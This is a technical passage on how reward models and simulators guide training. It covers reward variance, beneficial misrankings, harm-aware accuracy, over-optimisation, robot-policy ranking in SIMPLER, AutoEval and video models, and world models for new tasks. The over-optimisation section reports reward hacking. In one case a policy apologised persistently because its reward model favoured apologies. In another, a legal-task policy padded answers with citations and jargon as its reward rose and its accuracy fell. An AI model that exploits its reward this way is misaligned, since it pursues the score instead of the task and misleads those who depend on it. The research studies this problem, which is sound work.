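Both models have perfect ranking accuracy, and both use the full range from −1 to 1. If the policy has one adjustable parameter per answer, the gradient for the good answer is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. This gradient is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ with the wide model and $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ with the narrow one. Without the penalty, training with the narrow model takes 50 times as long to make the good answer dominate.

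With the penalty, training longer does not solve the problem. The best policy for the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this policy gives the good answer a probability above 99.9% under the wide model but only 55% under the narrow one.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power $-1/3$. In the example, the variance is 2,500 times smaller, so this lower bound is about 14 times higher. The bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one. It holds because the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient, so training cannot start slowly and then speed up. Razin and colleagues also show that training can be fast with a reward model that puts almost every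 pair in the wrong order, if it scores one good answer far above everything else.

To test this, they used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. Five of their reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. A sixth kept ArmoRM's exact order but compressed the differences. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them:

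| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained on 75% own answers | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Trained on 50% own answers | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Trained on 25% own answers | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Trained on 0% own answers | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True order, compressed | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |
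| True reward | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |

Training on the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, however, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general, because the comparison covered few models and deliberately included a perfectly accurate one with hardly any variance.

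Among four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own reward the most, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise more than with the others. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy.

How much the spread of scores matters must also depend on how the training algorithm uses them. Dividing the scores of each prompt's sampled answers by their standard deviation would remove most of the difference between the wide and narrow models, unless the sample included the terrible answer. It would also magnify noise in scores that are nearly equal.

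### How a wrong score can speed up learning

Misranking some answers can also make a reward model better at training a language model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to policy gradient favouring answers that are already common. The gradient multiplies an answer's probability by how far its score exceeds the average, so a common answer slightly above average can gain probability faster than a rare answer far above it.

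In one simulation, the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.05. A mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 0.5. Three bad answers, worth −1 each, share the remaining probability. The average score is 0, so the best answer's parameter grows at a rate of $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$ and the mediocre answer's at $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer becomes less likely at first. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average is close to 0.8, the best answer hardly ever appears, and learning stalls.

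Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average reward drops to −0.9, the best answer's parameter grows at $0.05 \times 1.9 = 0.095$, and the mediocre answer's parameter shrinks. The policy moves straight to the best answer. The reward variance starts at 0.82 with the true scores and 0.19 with the wrong ones, so low variance does not explain the difference. With the true scores, the variance collapses later, when the policy settles on the mediocre answer.

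Shang and colleagues prove that the time lost to the mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. If $p$ is the best answer's initial probability, the time is at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ with the true scores and at most proportional to $p^{-1}$ with the wrong score. But making the best answer a million times rarer increases the ratio between these bounds only about threefold.

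The theory assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, and this result also assumes that answers are unrelated. In a real language model, training on a mediocre answer also changes the probability of similar answers. If the best answer resembles the mediocre one, rewarding the mediocre one may help the policy reach the best one.

They divide errors by their effect on training:

- Harmful errors give a bad answer a high score, which can make the policy adopt it, or a middling score, which can make the policy stall there if the answer is common.
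- Benign errors usually have little effect. The wrong score is below the policy's average, so the answer would not have gained probability anyway, or the policy almost never gives that answer.
- Beneficial errors give a low score to a common, mediocre answer.

A similar choice arises when a program checks the answers. Shang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which it already followed much more often. When it earned half a point for each instruction, it learned only the easier one. When it earned a point only for following both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Withholding partial credit prevents the model from learning only the easier instruction, but training then depends on the model producing a fully correct answer by chance.

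### Counting only the mistakes likely to do harm

Ordinary ranking accuracy counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy forgives a misranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. For one preferred answer $y^+$ and $K$ rejected answers, the reward model passes if

$$\max_{k} r(x, y_k^-) < \max\big\{\,r(x,y^+),\; \bar{r}(x)\,\big\}$$

where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the average score of ten answers sampled from the policy. The measure therefore has to be recalculated for each policy, which is still much cheaper than training it.

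They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. Their results give these Spearman correlations between accuracy and the gain in true reward, along with the regret from choosing the most accurate reward model, as a share of the largest gain:

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, ordinary accuracy | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.21 | 0.34 |
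| Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | 0.29 | 0.39 | −0.19 | 0.34 |
| Regret, ordinary accuracy | 26% | 18% | 16% | 3% |
| Regret, harm-aware accuracy | 0% | 0% | 22% | 3% |

The harm-aware measure clearly helped with the two Llama models and made almost no difference to the correlation for the other two. The Qwen model had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and its own answers scored so low that hardly any rejected answer fell below the average. The two measures were therefore almost identical for this model. The regret figures rest on little evidence, because for both Llama models and OLMo the harm-aware measure replaced the same first choice with the same alternative, which happened to be the best reward model for Llama and a poor one for OLMo. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

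These measures still failed to predict the harm done by one reward model. Its ordinary accuracy was 0.828, the sixth highest of the 13. It gave OLMo the largest gain of all, 0.281, but lowered the true reward of the smaller Llama model by 1.945 and of Qwen by 0.969. A GPT model that compared answers from before and after training preferred the trained Llama's answers less than 1% of the time. Yet the reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that Llama model was 0.850, about the same as that of several reward models that worked well.

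Accuracy on unrelated prompts predicted the gain even less well. Shang and colleagues measured it on RewardBench 2, using labels from ArmoRM, and found that its correlation with the gain was negative for three of the four language models and about −0.9 for OLMo. The high correlation that Malik and colleagues found was for best-of-$n$, so the two results don't conflict. Shang and colleagues suggest that perhaps no measure based only on rankings can reliably predict training results.

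### Over-optimisation

A reward model can also rank ordinary answers well but misrank the unusual ones that a search or training run finds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard finding, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023. As they optimised harder against a learned reward model, with either best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning, its score kept rising, but the score from a stronger reward model eventually fell.

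*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model produces three answers with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes 60% of the true value with 40% of an irrelevant feature. Suppose only the third answer has this feature, with a value of 1. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. Yet if one draws pairs of different answers from the language model, the reward model ranks 92% of them correctly. Best-of-$n$ gives these results:

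| Answers drawn | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the worst answer is among them | 2% | 8% | 28% | 87% |
| Average true value of the answer chosen | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

Training follows the same curve. The best policy for the penalised objective has an average true value of 0.82 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.47 with $\lambda = 0.02$. The error on the worst answer seems harmless at first because that answer is rare, but optimisation makes the answer common. This is consistent with Shang and colleagues' theorem on rare answers, which guarantees that such errors stay harmless only for a limited training time. The theorem also requires the answer's initial probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially as that time grows.

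*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that when the reward is imperfect, true quality under methods such as best-of-$n$ can rise steadily, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on the conditions.

The problem persists in recent training runs. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, a separate measure of quality rose with the reward until about step 240, when it peaked at 31.2%. It then declined while the reward's own measure climbed to 72%, and by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. On science questions, quality fell 22 points from its peak.

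In a legal reasoning task described in *Better Call Reward* (2026), accuracy fell early in training while reward rose. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 and accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The KL divergence from the original policy was still below 0.01 at step 45, so staying close to the original model did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

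The error that a policy exploits can be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy began apologising persistently, and training collapsed.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) emphasises that optimisation changes the answers the reward model has to judge, so accuracy measured beforehand becomes out of date. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate on the public dataset but not on the policy's own answers were poor for training and tended to cause over-optimisation. With more accurate reward models, the policy usually needed to change less to reach a given true reward. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), collecting new comparisons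 of the policy's current answers and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller improvement than the last.

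## Ranking robot policies inside simulators and video models

Comparing robot policies is much slower than collecting and comparing sixteen answers from a language model, which takes seconds. It requires physical trials, and someone has to reset the scene after each one. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoEval* that one published comparison of the OpenVLA policy with its rivals took more than 2,500 trials and 100 hours of human labour. Developers need such comparisons throughout a project, because every change to the data or the training produces a new version of the policy. Usually they only need to know which version is better, not exactly how often each one succeeds.

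### SIMPLER: realistic enough to rank policies

Li and colleagues introduced the MMRV measure to test SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks that imitate two real robot setups. They wanted the simulator to reproduce the relative performance of policies trained on real data. They intended it to guide developers, not to replace real trials. They compared simulated and real results over about 1,500 episodes.

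A policy may fail in simulation because the simulated arm moves differently from the real one. To prevent this, Li and colleagues replayed recorded actions in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the gripper followed its recorded path. On a task of picking up a Coke can, MMRV was 0.031 with the adjusted joints, and 0.070 and 0.100 with two less accurate settings.

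A policy may also fail because the simulated images look unfamiliar. Replicating every room exactly would take too much work, so the researchers put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the robot. Doing only part of this could make the ranking worse than doing none of it. On drawer tasks with three policies, MMRV was 0.087 with no matching, 0.142 with a matched background and drawer but an unmatched robot, and 0.050 with everything matched.

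Some physical inaccuracies affected the ranking much less. Li and colleagues varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction by a factor of eight. Success rates changed moderately, but MMRV stayed at 0.031.

These are the success rates for picking up the can, with 75 real trials of each policy:

| Policy | Real robot | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of the way through training | 0.920 | 0.710 |
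| RT-2-X | 0.907 | 0.787 |
| RT-1, fully trained | 0.853 | 0.857 |
| RT-1-X | 0.760 | 0.567 |
| Octo-Base | 0.293 | 0.170 |
| RT-1, start of training | 0.133 | 0.027 |

The Pearson correlation between the columns is 0.976, yet the simulator puts the top three policies in reverse order. A developer who deployed the policy the simulator ranks first would get a success rate 0.067 below that of the best policy. That difference is only five trials out of 75, so the real order of the top three is uncertain. The correlation is high largely because the pool includes two much weaker policies. Without them, it falls to 0.62.

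On two other tasks, moving one object near another and operating drawers, the policy that ranked first in simulation was also the best in reality. There was a larger error lower in the ranking for moving objects, where Octo-Base scored slightly below the barely trained RT-1 in simulation, even though their real success rates were 35% and 2%. Developers also want to avoid real trials because a poor policy can damage the robot. Operators stopped testing the barely trained RT-1 on the drawer task after two attempts because of that risk.

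An easier way to compare policies is by validation error, the squared distance between the actions a policy predicts and those in recorded demonstrations. Its MMRV averaged about 0.38 over these three tasks, compared with less than 0.07 for SIMPLER. The test wasn't entirely fair, because this robot had no public validation set and Li and colleagues had to use training demonstrations instead.

SIMPLER also predicted a weakness that nobody had yet tested on a real robot. In simulation, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, and RT-1-X less so. When Li and colleagues then covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to zero and RT-1-X's from 76% to 52%.

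### Choosing the wrong policy for a task and the right one overall

Zhou and colleagues built AutoEval to reduce the human work in real trials instead of simulating them. A vision-language model trained on about 1,000 images detects whether the robot succeeded, and a learned policy then puts the objects back. If the objects repeatedly fail to return to their places, the system calls a person. One station ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours with three human interventions. Real trials have errors too. After about eight hours, the motors overheated and the measured success rate began to fall, so the researchers added regular breaks.

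AutoEval tested six public policies on five tasks and compared its results with 50 human-run trials of each policy on each task. Both methods identified the same best policy on every task, and AutoEval's average MMRV was 0.015. Validation error again ranked the policies badly, tending to reverse their real order. The policy with the lowest error, the low-level controller of the SuSIE system, failed all 250 human-run trials.

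The same policies also ran in SIMPLER on four of the tasks. (The simulator could not handle the fifth, folding a cloth.) Zhou and colleagues reused SIMPLER's existing sink scene and built a new drawer scene by following its instructions. Their figures give this comparison:

| Task | Simulator's first choice | Its simulated success | Its real success | Best real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | Open π0 | 68% | 48% | 80% |
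| Close drawer | SuSIE | 82% | 26% | 98% |
| Eggplant to basket | Open π0 | 90% | 14% | 76% |
| Eggplant to sink | Open π0 | 12% | 94% | 94% |

A developer who used the simulator to choose a policy for each task would lose 42 percentage points on average, compared with 58 for choosing at random. This small improvement came entirely from the last task. On that task, the simulator underestimated the best policy by 82 points but still ranked it first, because the other five, which failed every real trial, scored at most 6% in simulation.

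The result is very different if the developer wants one policy for all four tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the simulator correctly ranks Open π0 first and MiniVLA second, and its only clear mistake is to swap the third and fourth policies. This is partly luck, because the simulator overrated Open π0 by 76 points on one eggplant task and underrated it by 82 on the other, so the errors nearly cancelled. Still, averaging over many tasks gives task-specific errors more chance to cancel.

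The SIMPLER results also show why a simulator that worked for one set of policies may fail for another. Li and colleagues' simulator was wrong about success rates too, but mostly in the same direction for every policy. In the SIMPLER results, the errors differed greatly between policies, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to each policy reacting differently to the remaining gaps between simulation and reality.

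### Video models as simulators

An engineer has to build every object in a conventional simulator. A learned video model needs only a starting image and the robot's actions to generate what the cameras would see next, so researchers can use it to evaluate policies in a new place from a photograph.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on DROID, a large dataset of real robot manipulation. They used it to rank eight generalist policies and compared the ranking with the leaderboard of *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a real-world evaluation spread across several institutions. In their ICML 2026 abstract, *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, they call the system WorldArena, which is also the name of an unrelated benchmark. The number of simulated trials is 4,188 in the abstract and 4,186 in the full paper.

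Each trial starts from the first image of a real RoboArena episode. The policy chooses an action based on the image, the model generates the next images, and the policy responds to those. After 30 simulated seconds, GPT-4o scores the video. The model's errors compound in this closed loop and can also mislead the policy. To help the model handle imperfect input, Jeon and colleagues trained it partly on its own partially denoised frames. They mixed in noisy versions of real frames to keep the recorded actions matched to their real effects.

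Sometimes the model makes an object vanish just as the robot picks it up. A judge that records only success or failure would blame the policy. Jeon and colleagues therefore used a scale from 0 to 5, which gives partial credit for progress before the model failed. The resulting scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard and a Spearman correlation of 0.970. One tie and one swap of neighbours among the eight policies would give that Spearman value. Success-or-failure scoring had a Spearman correlation of 0.922, equivalent to only two more swaps, so the advantage of the finer scale is uncertain.

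Even with a Pearson correlation of 0.989, the unexplained part of the leaderboard scores has a standard deviation of about 15% of the spread among the eight policies, so policies closer together than that could easily change places. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge lowered the correlation to 0.944.

The whole evaluation took about 100 processor-hours on H100s. Jeon and colleagues then edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine and an operating room, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. The new scenery therefore hardly changed the model's ranking. That would be a fault if the policies' true order is different in a place like a mine, but no real robot was tested in those places to find out.

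*OSCAR* (2026) describes a similar test with seven policies in 65 RoboArena sessions. GPT-5 made 1,365 pairwise comparisons of the generated videos. The researchers converted these into a ranking and report that it correlates significantly with real performance. However, their model generated videos from supplied robot actions instead of letting each policy react to the generated images. This is an easier test if those actions came from the real episodes, because they already reflect what the robot saw. For example, a robot that missed a cup would have reached for it again, and the second reach in the recorded actions would reveal the miss.

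### Visual quality and task success

A video can look realistic even if the robot in it ignores its commands. In a small test with a robot pushing objects, Jeon and colleagues found that two methods of training a model on its own generated frames produced plausible videos that followed the robot's actions less accurately. These methods pair each recorded action with a generated scene in which nobody took that action. The model therefore learns the wrong link between actions and their effects.

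In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu and colleagues cite two benchmarks that measured both how good a model's videos look and how useful the model is. The other WorldArena compares 16 measures of video quality with practical tests, such as whether a model can evaluate policies or guide a planner. The models that looked best were not always the most useful. RoboWM-Bench converts generated videos into robot actions and checks whether those actions complete the task, which video quality did not reliably predict. World-in-World, a benchmark presented at ICLR 2026, has agents use video models to make decisions. Its developers also found that visual quality alone did not guarantee success, and that how accurately the model followed the agent's actions mattered more.

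Yu and colleagues see this as objective mismatch again, in a field that has largely forgotten the earlier work on it. They arrange the evidence for a world model on a ladder of eight levels:

| Level | Question | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Visual plausibility | Does the video look real? | Human preference, image quality |
| 1. Logged-future prediction | Does it match what happened in a recording? | Squared error, image similarity |
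| 2. Semantic alignment | Does it show the right task and objects? | Judgement by a vision-language model |
| 3. Physical plausibility | Do objects behave as physics requires? | Tests of contact, depth and permanence |
| 4. Action controllability | Does a different action have the right effect? | Running several actions from one state |
| 5. Outcome fidelity | Does it predict success or reward correctly? | Error in predicted value |
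| 6. Policy ranking | Does it put policies in their true order? | Rank correlation, pairwise accuracy, MMRV |
| 7. Policy optimisation | Does using it lead to better decisions? | Real improvement of a policy or plan |

A higher level gives more direct evidence that a model is useful for decisions, but a model does not have to pass the levels in order. Some planners use models that predict compressed states instead of images, so levels 0 and 1 hardly apply to those models. The levels also differ in several ways at once. For example, levels 1 and 6 differ both in what they measure and in whether a policy reacts to the model's own output.

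Yu and colleagues then classified about forty papers on models meant for training or evaluating policies, or for related uses such as generating robot data. Levels 1 and 7 were the most common, and many papers reported only those two. A good result at level 7 may owe as much to the reward model or the training algorithm as to the world model, and a level 1 result does little to show which was responsible. Only about a dozen papers measured policy ranking. One of them, dWorldEval, reported Pearson's correlation and MMRV for a diffusion-based video model, and tested whether the model responded correctly to actions. These counts are based on the measures listed in the survey's tables, not on a full audit of every paper.

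Yu and colleagues accept visual quality and a sensible match to the instructions as proper main targets for a model meant to generate videos. They also consider visual measures useful for finding faults, filtering synthetic data and helping people interpret a model's output. In some areas, these measures may also predict how useful a model is for decisions, but researchers should check this before relying on it.

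### Why a good ranking does not justify training inside the model

Yu and colleagues place policy ranking below policy optimisation because a fixed set of policies tests the model only in the situations those policies reach. Suppose a video model wrongly makes a cup stick to the gripper whenever the two touch. The model may still rank a set of policies perfectly if they always close the gripper properly. But a policy trained inside the model can learn to tap the cup without closing the gripper, which would work every time in the model but never on a real robot.

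The policies that SIMPLER, AutoEval and RoboWorld ranked could not have learned such tricks, because their developers trained them on real data rather than against the evaluator. Ranking these policies well is therefore weak evidence that a simulator or video model would correctly judge a policy trained inside it. A developer who tries many versions of a policy and always keeps the one with the highest simulated score runs a milder form of the same risk.

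To measure the problem, Yu and colleagues propose the exploitability gap. If $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy that an optimiser finds inside the model, then

$$\mathrm{XGap} = \hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - J(\hat{\pi})$$

which is its predicted return minus its real return. In the cup example, with success worth 1, the gap is 1. Yu and colleagues found essentially no paper among the forty that reported this gap. For the cheetah policy mentioned earlier from Ariq and Ahmad's experiment, the difference between predicted and real return was 43 before training inside the model and 223 afterwards.

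The change in that difference is more informative than the gap alone. The earlier model that doubled every reward has a large exploitability gap, but its best policy is also the best in reality. A model with no gap can still lead to a poor choice if its estimate is correct for a mediocre policy but too low for all the better ones. Yu and colleagues recommend reporting the gap together with the policy's real improvement over a baseline and, where the best possible performance is known, its regret.

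Training inside a model can still work. Many papers in the survey report that it improved policies, sometimes on real robots. But showing that a trained policy improved requires testing it in reality, and a ranking of older policies cannot replace that test.

Yu and colleagues also suggest a pairwise accuracy of at least 75% as an example pass mark for ranking policies on simple manipulation tasks. This is too lenient when the policies differ widely in performance. The earlier model that could only tell five good policies from five bad ones would be expected to pass, with 78%. Comparing reported MMRV values also requires care, because Yu and colleagues' formula counts places in the ranking, whereas Li and colleagues' uses differences in real performance.

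Fully testing whether plans exploit a model's mistakes is expensive on real robots, so one proposal is to use a smaller set of checks. Researchers would run a few alternative actions from closely matched starting positions, rank three to five policies of clearly different strength, and carry out the plans that the model scores highest. Such different policies are easy to rank, so ranking them correctly is weak evidence that the model can choose between two similar versions. Carrying out the top-scored plans is more informative, because those plans are the most likely to depend on the model's mistakes.

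## Models that must serve tasks not known in advance

Engineers often want to keep using a world model after the task changes, but a ranking of robot policies applies only to the tasks on which the policies ran. Engineers cannot check how the model ranks options under a reward that nobody has written yet. This is the best argument for accurate prediction, because a model that predicts everything correctly will rank the options correctly under any reward.

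### A model that leaves out colour

Suppose a robot earns 10 for putting a block in a box, and pays 1 to fetch the near block or 3 to fetch the far one. One block is red and the other blue, and each is the near one half the time. The near block is worth 9 and the far block 7, whatever their colours. A model trained only on values can therefore leave out colour and still rank the two actions perfectly. Then the owner decides that only red blocks earn the 10:

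| | Fetch the near block | Fetch the far block |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 9 | 7 |
| New task, near block is red | 9 | −3 |
| New task, far block is red | −1 | 7 |

A robot whose model includes colour can earn 8 on average in the new task. Without colour, the planner cannot distinguish the last two rows, so it must treat them the same. Always fetching the near block earns 4 on average, always fetching the far one earns 2, and choosing at random earns an average between the two. No planner using the model without colour can do better than 4, because a longer search only produces more predictions that omit colour. The engineers would have to retrain that model on data that show the colours, whereas a model that already predicted colour could be used for the new reward immediately.

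In the earlier gridworld, noise on a seemingly irrelevant bit became harmful when a second task depended on it. Leaving out colour is the extreme case of such noise, though it would do no harm if the owner changed only the penalty for fetching.

### What success at many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (*General agents contain world models*, 2025) prove that an agent cannot leave much out of its world model if it has to reach a wide enough range of goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and does not choose at random. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at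 least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with probability 0.7, and the agent has to take that action ten times. It can bet that it will reach the state at most $k$ times, or that it will reach it more than $k$ times. The chance of reaching it at most six times is 35%, and the chance of reaching it at most seven times is 62%. A good agent therefore switches bets when $k$ rises from 6 to 7, which reveals that the probability is about 0.7. Correct choices across enough goals determine the probability, though a single correct choice gives little information about its size.

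If $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.25 for goals with 10 sub-goals and 0.07 for goals with 100. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 5,600 sub-goals. The bound is also loose for rare events. With 100 sub-goals and $P = 0.001$, it is almost five times $P$, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

Richens and colleagues also prove an exception for an agent that only has to succeed at goals that are decided by its next step. In that case, the agent's choices can't be used to derive useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

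In a test of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agent mastered longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent only partly observes. It also simplifies the goals. In the original proof, a bet on ten attempts covers all 1,024 possible sequences of hits and misses, while the new proof needs goals with only two sequences.

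These theorems show that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent plans with it. They also don't apply to an agent with only a few tasks. A model that ignores colour may be good enough for such an agent.

### Learning values for several rewards

Training on several rewards is an alternative to predicting everything, because each additional value function shrinks the set of equivalent models. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, work out when only the true model remains. They take an agent's action values, policies and rewards, and search for the transitions that make the Bellman equation hold. If the values are exact and the environment is finite, almost any single reward function is enough when the transitions are deterministic. When the transitions are random, almost any set of at least as many reward functions as states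 is enough.

Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agents' value estimates were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. They then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were close to optimal on three new goals, including one that rewarded a particular joint velocity, although the original agents' training rewards had not involved velocity.

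Velocity affects where the arm goes next, so the values of the position goals depend on it. Because a block's colour affects nothing in the original task, two states that differ only in colour would have the same value under every reward that ignores colour, and the values could not be used to distinguish them. Training on several rewards can therefore recover a feature that influences those rewards indirectly, but not one that is irrelevant to all of them. The experiments also used small environments, and the extraction method requires the reward functions as well as the agent's values.

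### What each transition teaches

Predicting observations also gives a model more to learn from. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, while the reward is a single number. Before the agent finds any reward, the model can learn little from value estimates, but it can still learn from each step where an action leads. Value targets are also sums of many uncertain future rewards, and they change as the policy improves, while the effect of an action stays the same. However, most of the numbers in an image may describe the background.

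Yue and colleagues combined latent-state prediction with value training on a benchmark of 26 Atari games that allows little practice time. An agent trained to predict its own latent states scored 33.7% of the human level, averaged over the middle half of runs. Predicting rewards as well raised this to 35.4%, and adding their value loss instead raised it to 39.7%, so value training still helped an agent that already predicted states. They also credit EfficientZero, which adds latent-state prediction to MuZero, with the first superhuman result on this benchmark. The humanoid agents described earlier also needed both losses.

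Extra prediction objectives may matter less when experience is plentiful. Guei and colleagues trained MuZero with several loss weights for reconstructing the screen or board and for matching latent states. Changing these weights had no clear effect on playing strength in Go or Breakout.

### High reward with poor predictions

Adding a prediction loss does not guarantee accurate predictions. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel. DreamerV3 reconstructs its observations, TD-MPC2 learns rewards and values without reconstruction, and LeWorldModel learns only to predict latent states. They gave each model a starting point and a recorded sequence of actions, then measured how well its predicted latent states agreed with the ones it encoded from the real observations, where 100% is perfect agreement.

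These are some of the results for swinging up the pole on a cart. The image-based versions saw one frame and the true velocities:

| | Agreement after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, from the true state | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, from an image and velocities | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, from the true state | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel, from an image and velocities | 94.4% | 195 |

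With images, TD-MPC2's predictions were almost useless after 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds, but it earned nearly as much reward as before. To find out why, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its reward, value and policy networks and planned with the learned dynamics alone. Versions with accurate dynamics did as well as the complete agent. On the cart and a pendulum, the versions trained on ordinary images had inaccurate dynamics and earned much less reward than before. The removed networks had been making up for the bad predictions, but they are specific to the original task and could not be relied on to do the same for a new one.

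LeWorldModel, by contrast, predicted accurately but earned little reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that a swing-up takes longer than 30 steps, so accuracy over 30 steps is not enough to plan the whole movement. LeWorldModel also has no learned value function to estimate the reward after the plan ends. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training for accuracy made control worse.

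Reconstructing images did not solve the problem either. DreamerV3's agreement after 10 steps was 64% when it learned from images and 95% when it learned from the true state. For all three models, velocities were harder to recover from the latent states than positions, so a new reward for speed would depend on the information the models represent worst. However, the test episodes used random actions, so some of the errors may be in states that a trained agent rarely visits.

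### When the environment changes

An accurate model stays accurate if only the reward changes, but even a perfect model becomes wrong and has to learn again if the environment changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) compared how three agents handle changes in the environment. Dreamer learns a latent world model, WorldCloner learns explicit rules about what each action does, and PPO has no world model.

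When a different key began to open a door, Dreamer adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO. When previously safe lava became harmful, Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted equally fast, and PPO never regained the best performance. But when lava became safe and opened a shortcut, Dreamer never found the shortcut, while WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO. An agent that has learned to avoid lava may never collect the data that would correct its model. These results favour learning a model over having none, but the experiments didn't compare accurate models with value-equivalent ones.

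Richens and colleagues note that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. For example, suppose a lamp's brightness and a light meter's reading always change together. A model that predicts both correctly is enough for any goal in that environment. But it need not represent which causes the other, so it may wrongly predict that covering the meter will darken the lamp.

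### Comparing predictions with what happened

Anyone can check a prediction that a block will end up on the left of a table by looking at the table, but a value-equivalent latent state need not correspond to anything visible. The decoder that Guei and colleagues trained jointly with MuZero accurately recovered the stones in Go and Gomoku for recent positions. For positions from early in training, which the final agent rarely encountered, it produced blurry stones that were not on the actual board.

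In Breakout, the decoder did not show the ball even for the current screen, before MuZero had simulated any moves. Yet the agent scored 359, compared with 383 for a version without the decoder. The latent state probably contained information about the ball, since it is hard to play Breakout without it. The ball covers very few pixels, so the decoder could match most of the picture without drawing it. A feature missing from the decoded picture may therefore still be in the latent state.

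*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) mapped the latent states of an agent that drives a car up a hill. The map strongly distorted the true positions and velocities, so a person could not read the car's position directly from it. It grouped states that the car could quickly move between, whereas in the true coordinates, states with high values were often next to states with low values.

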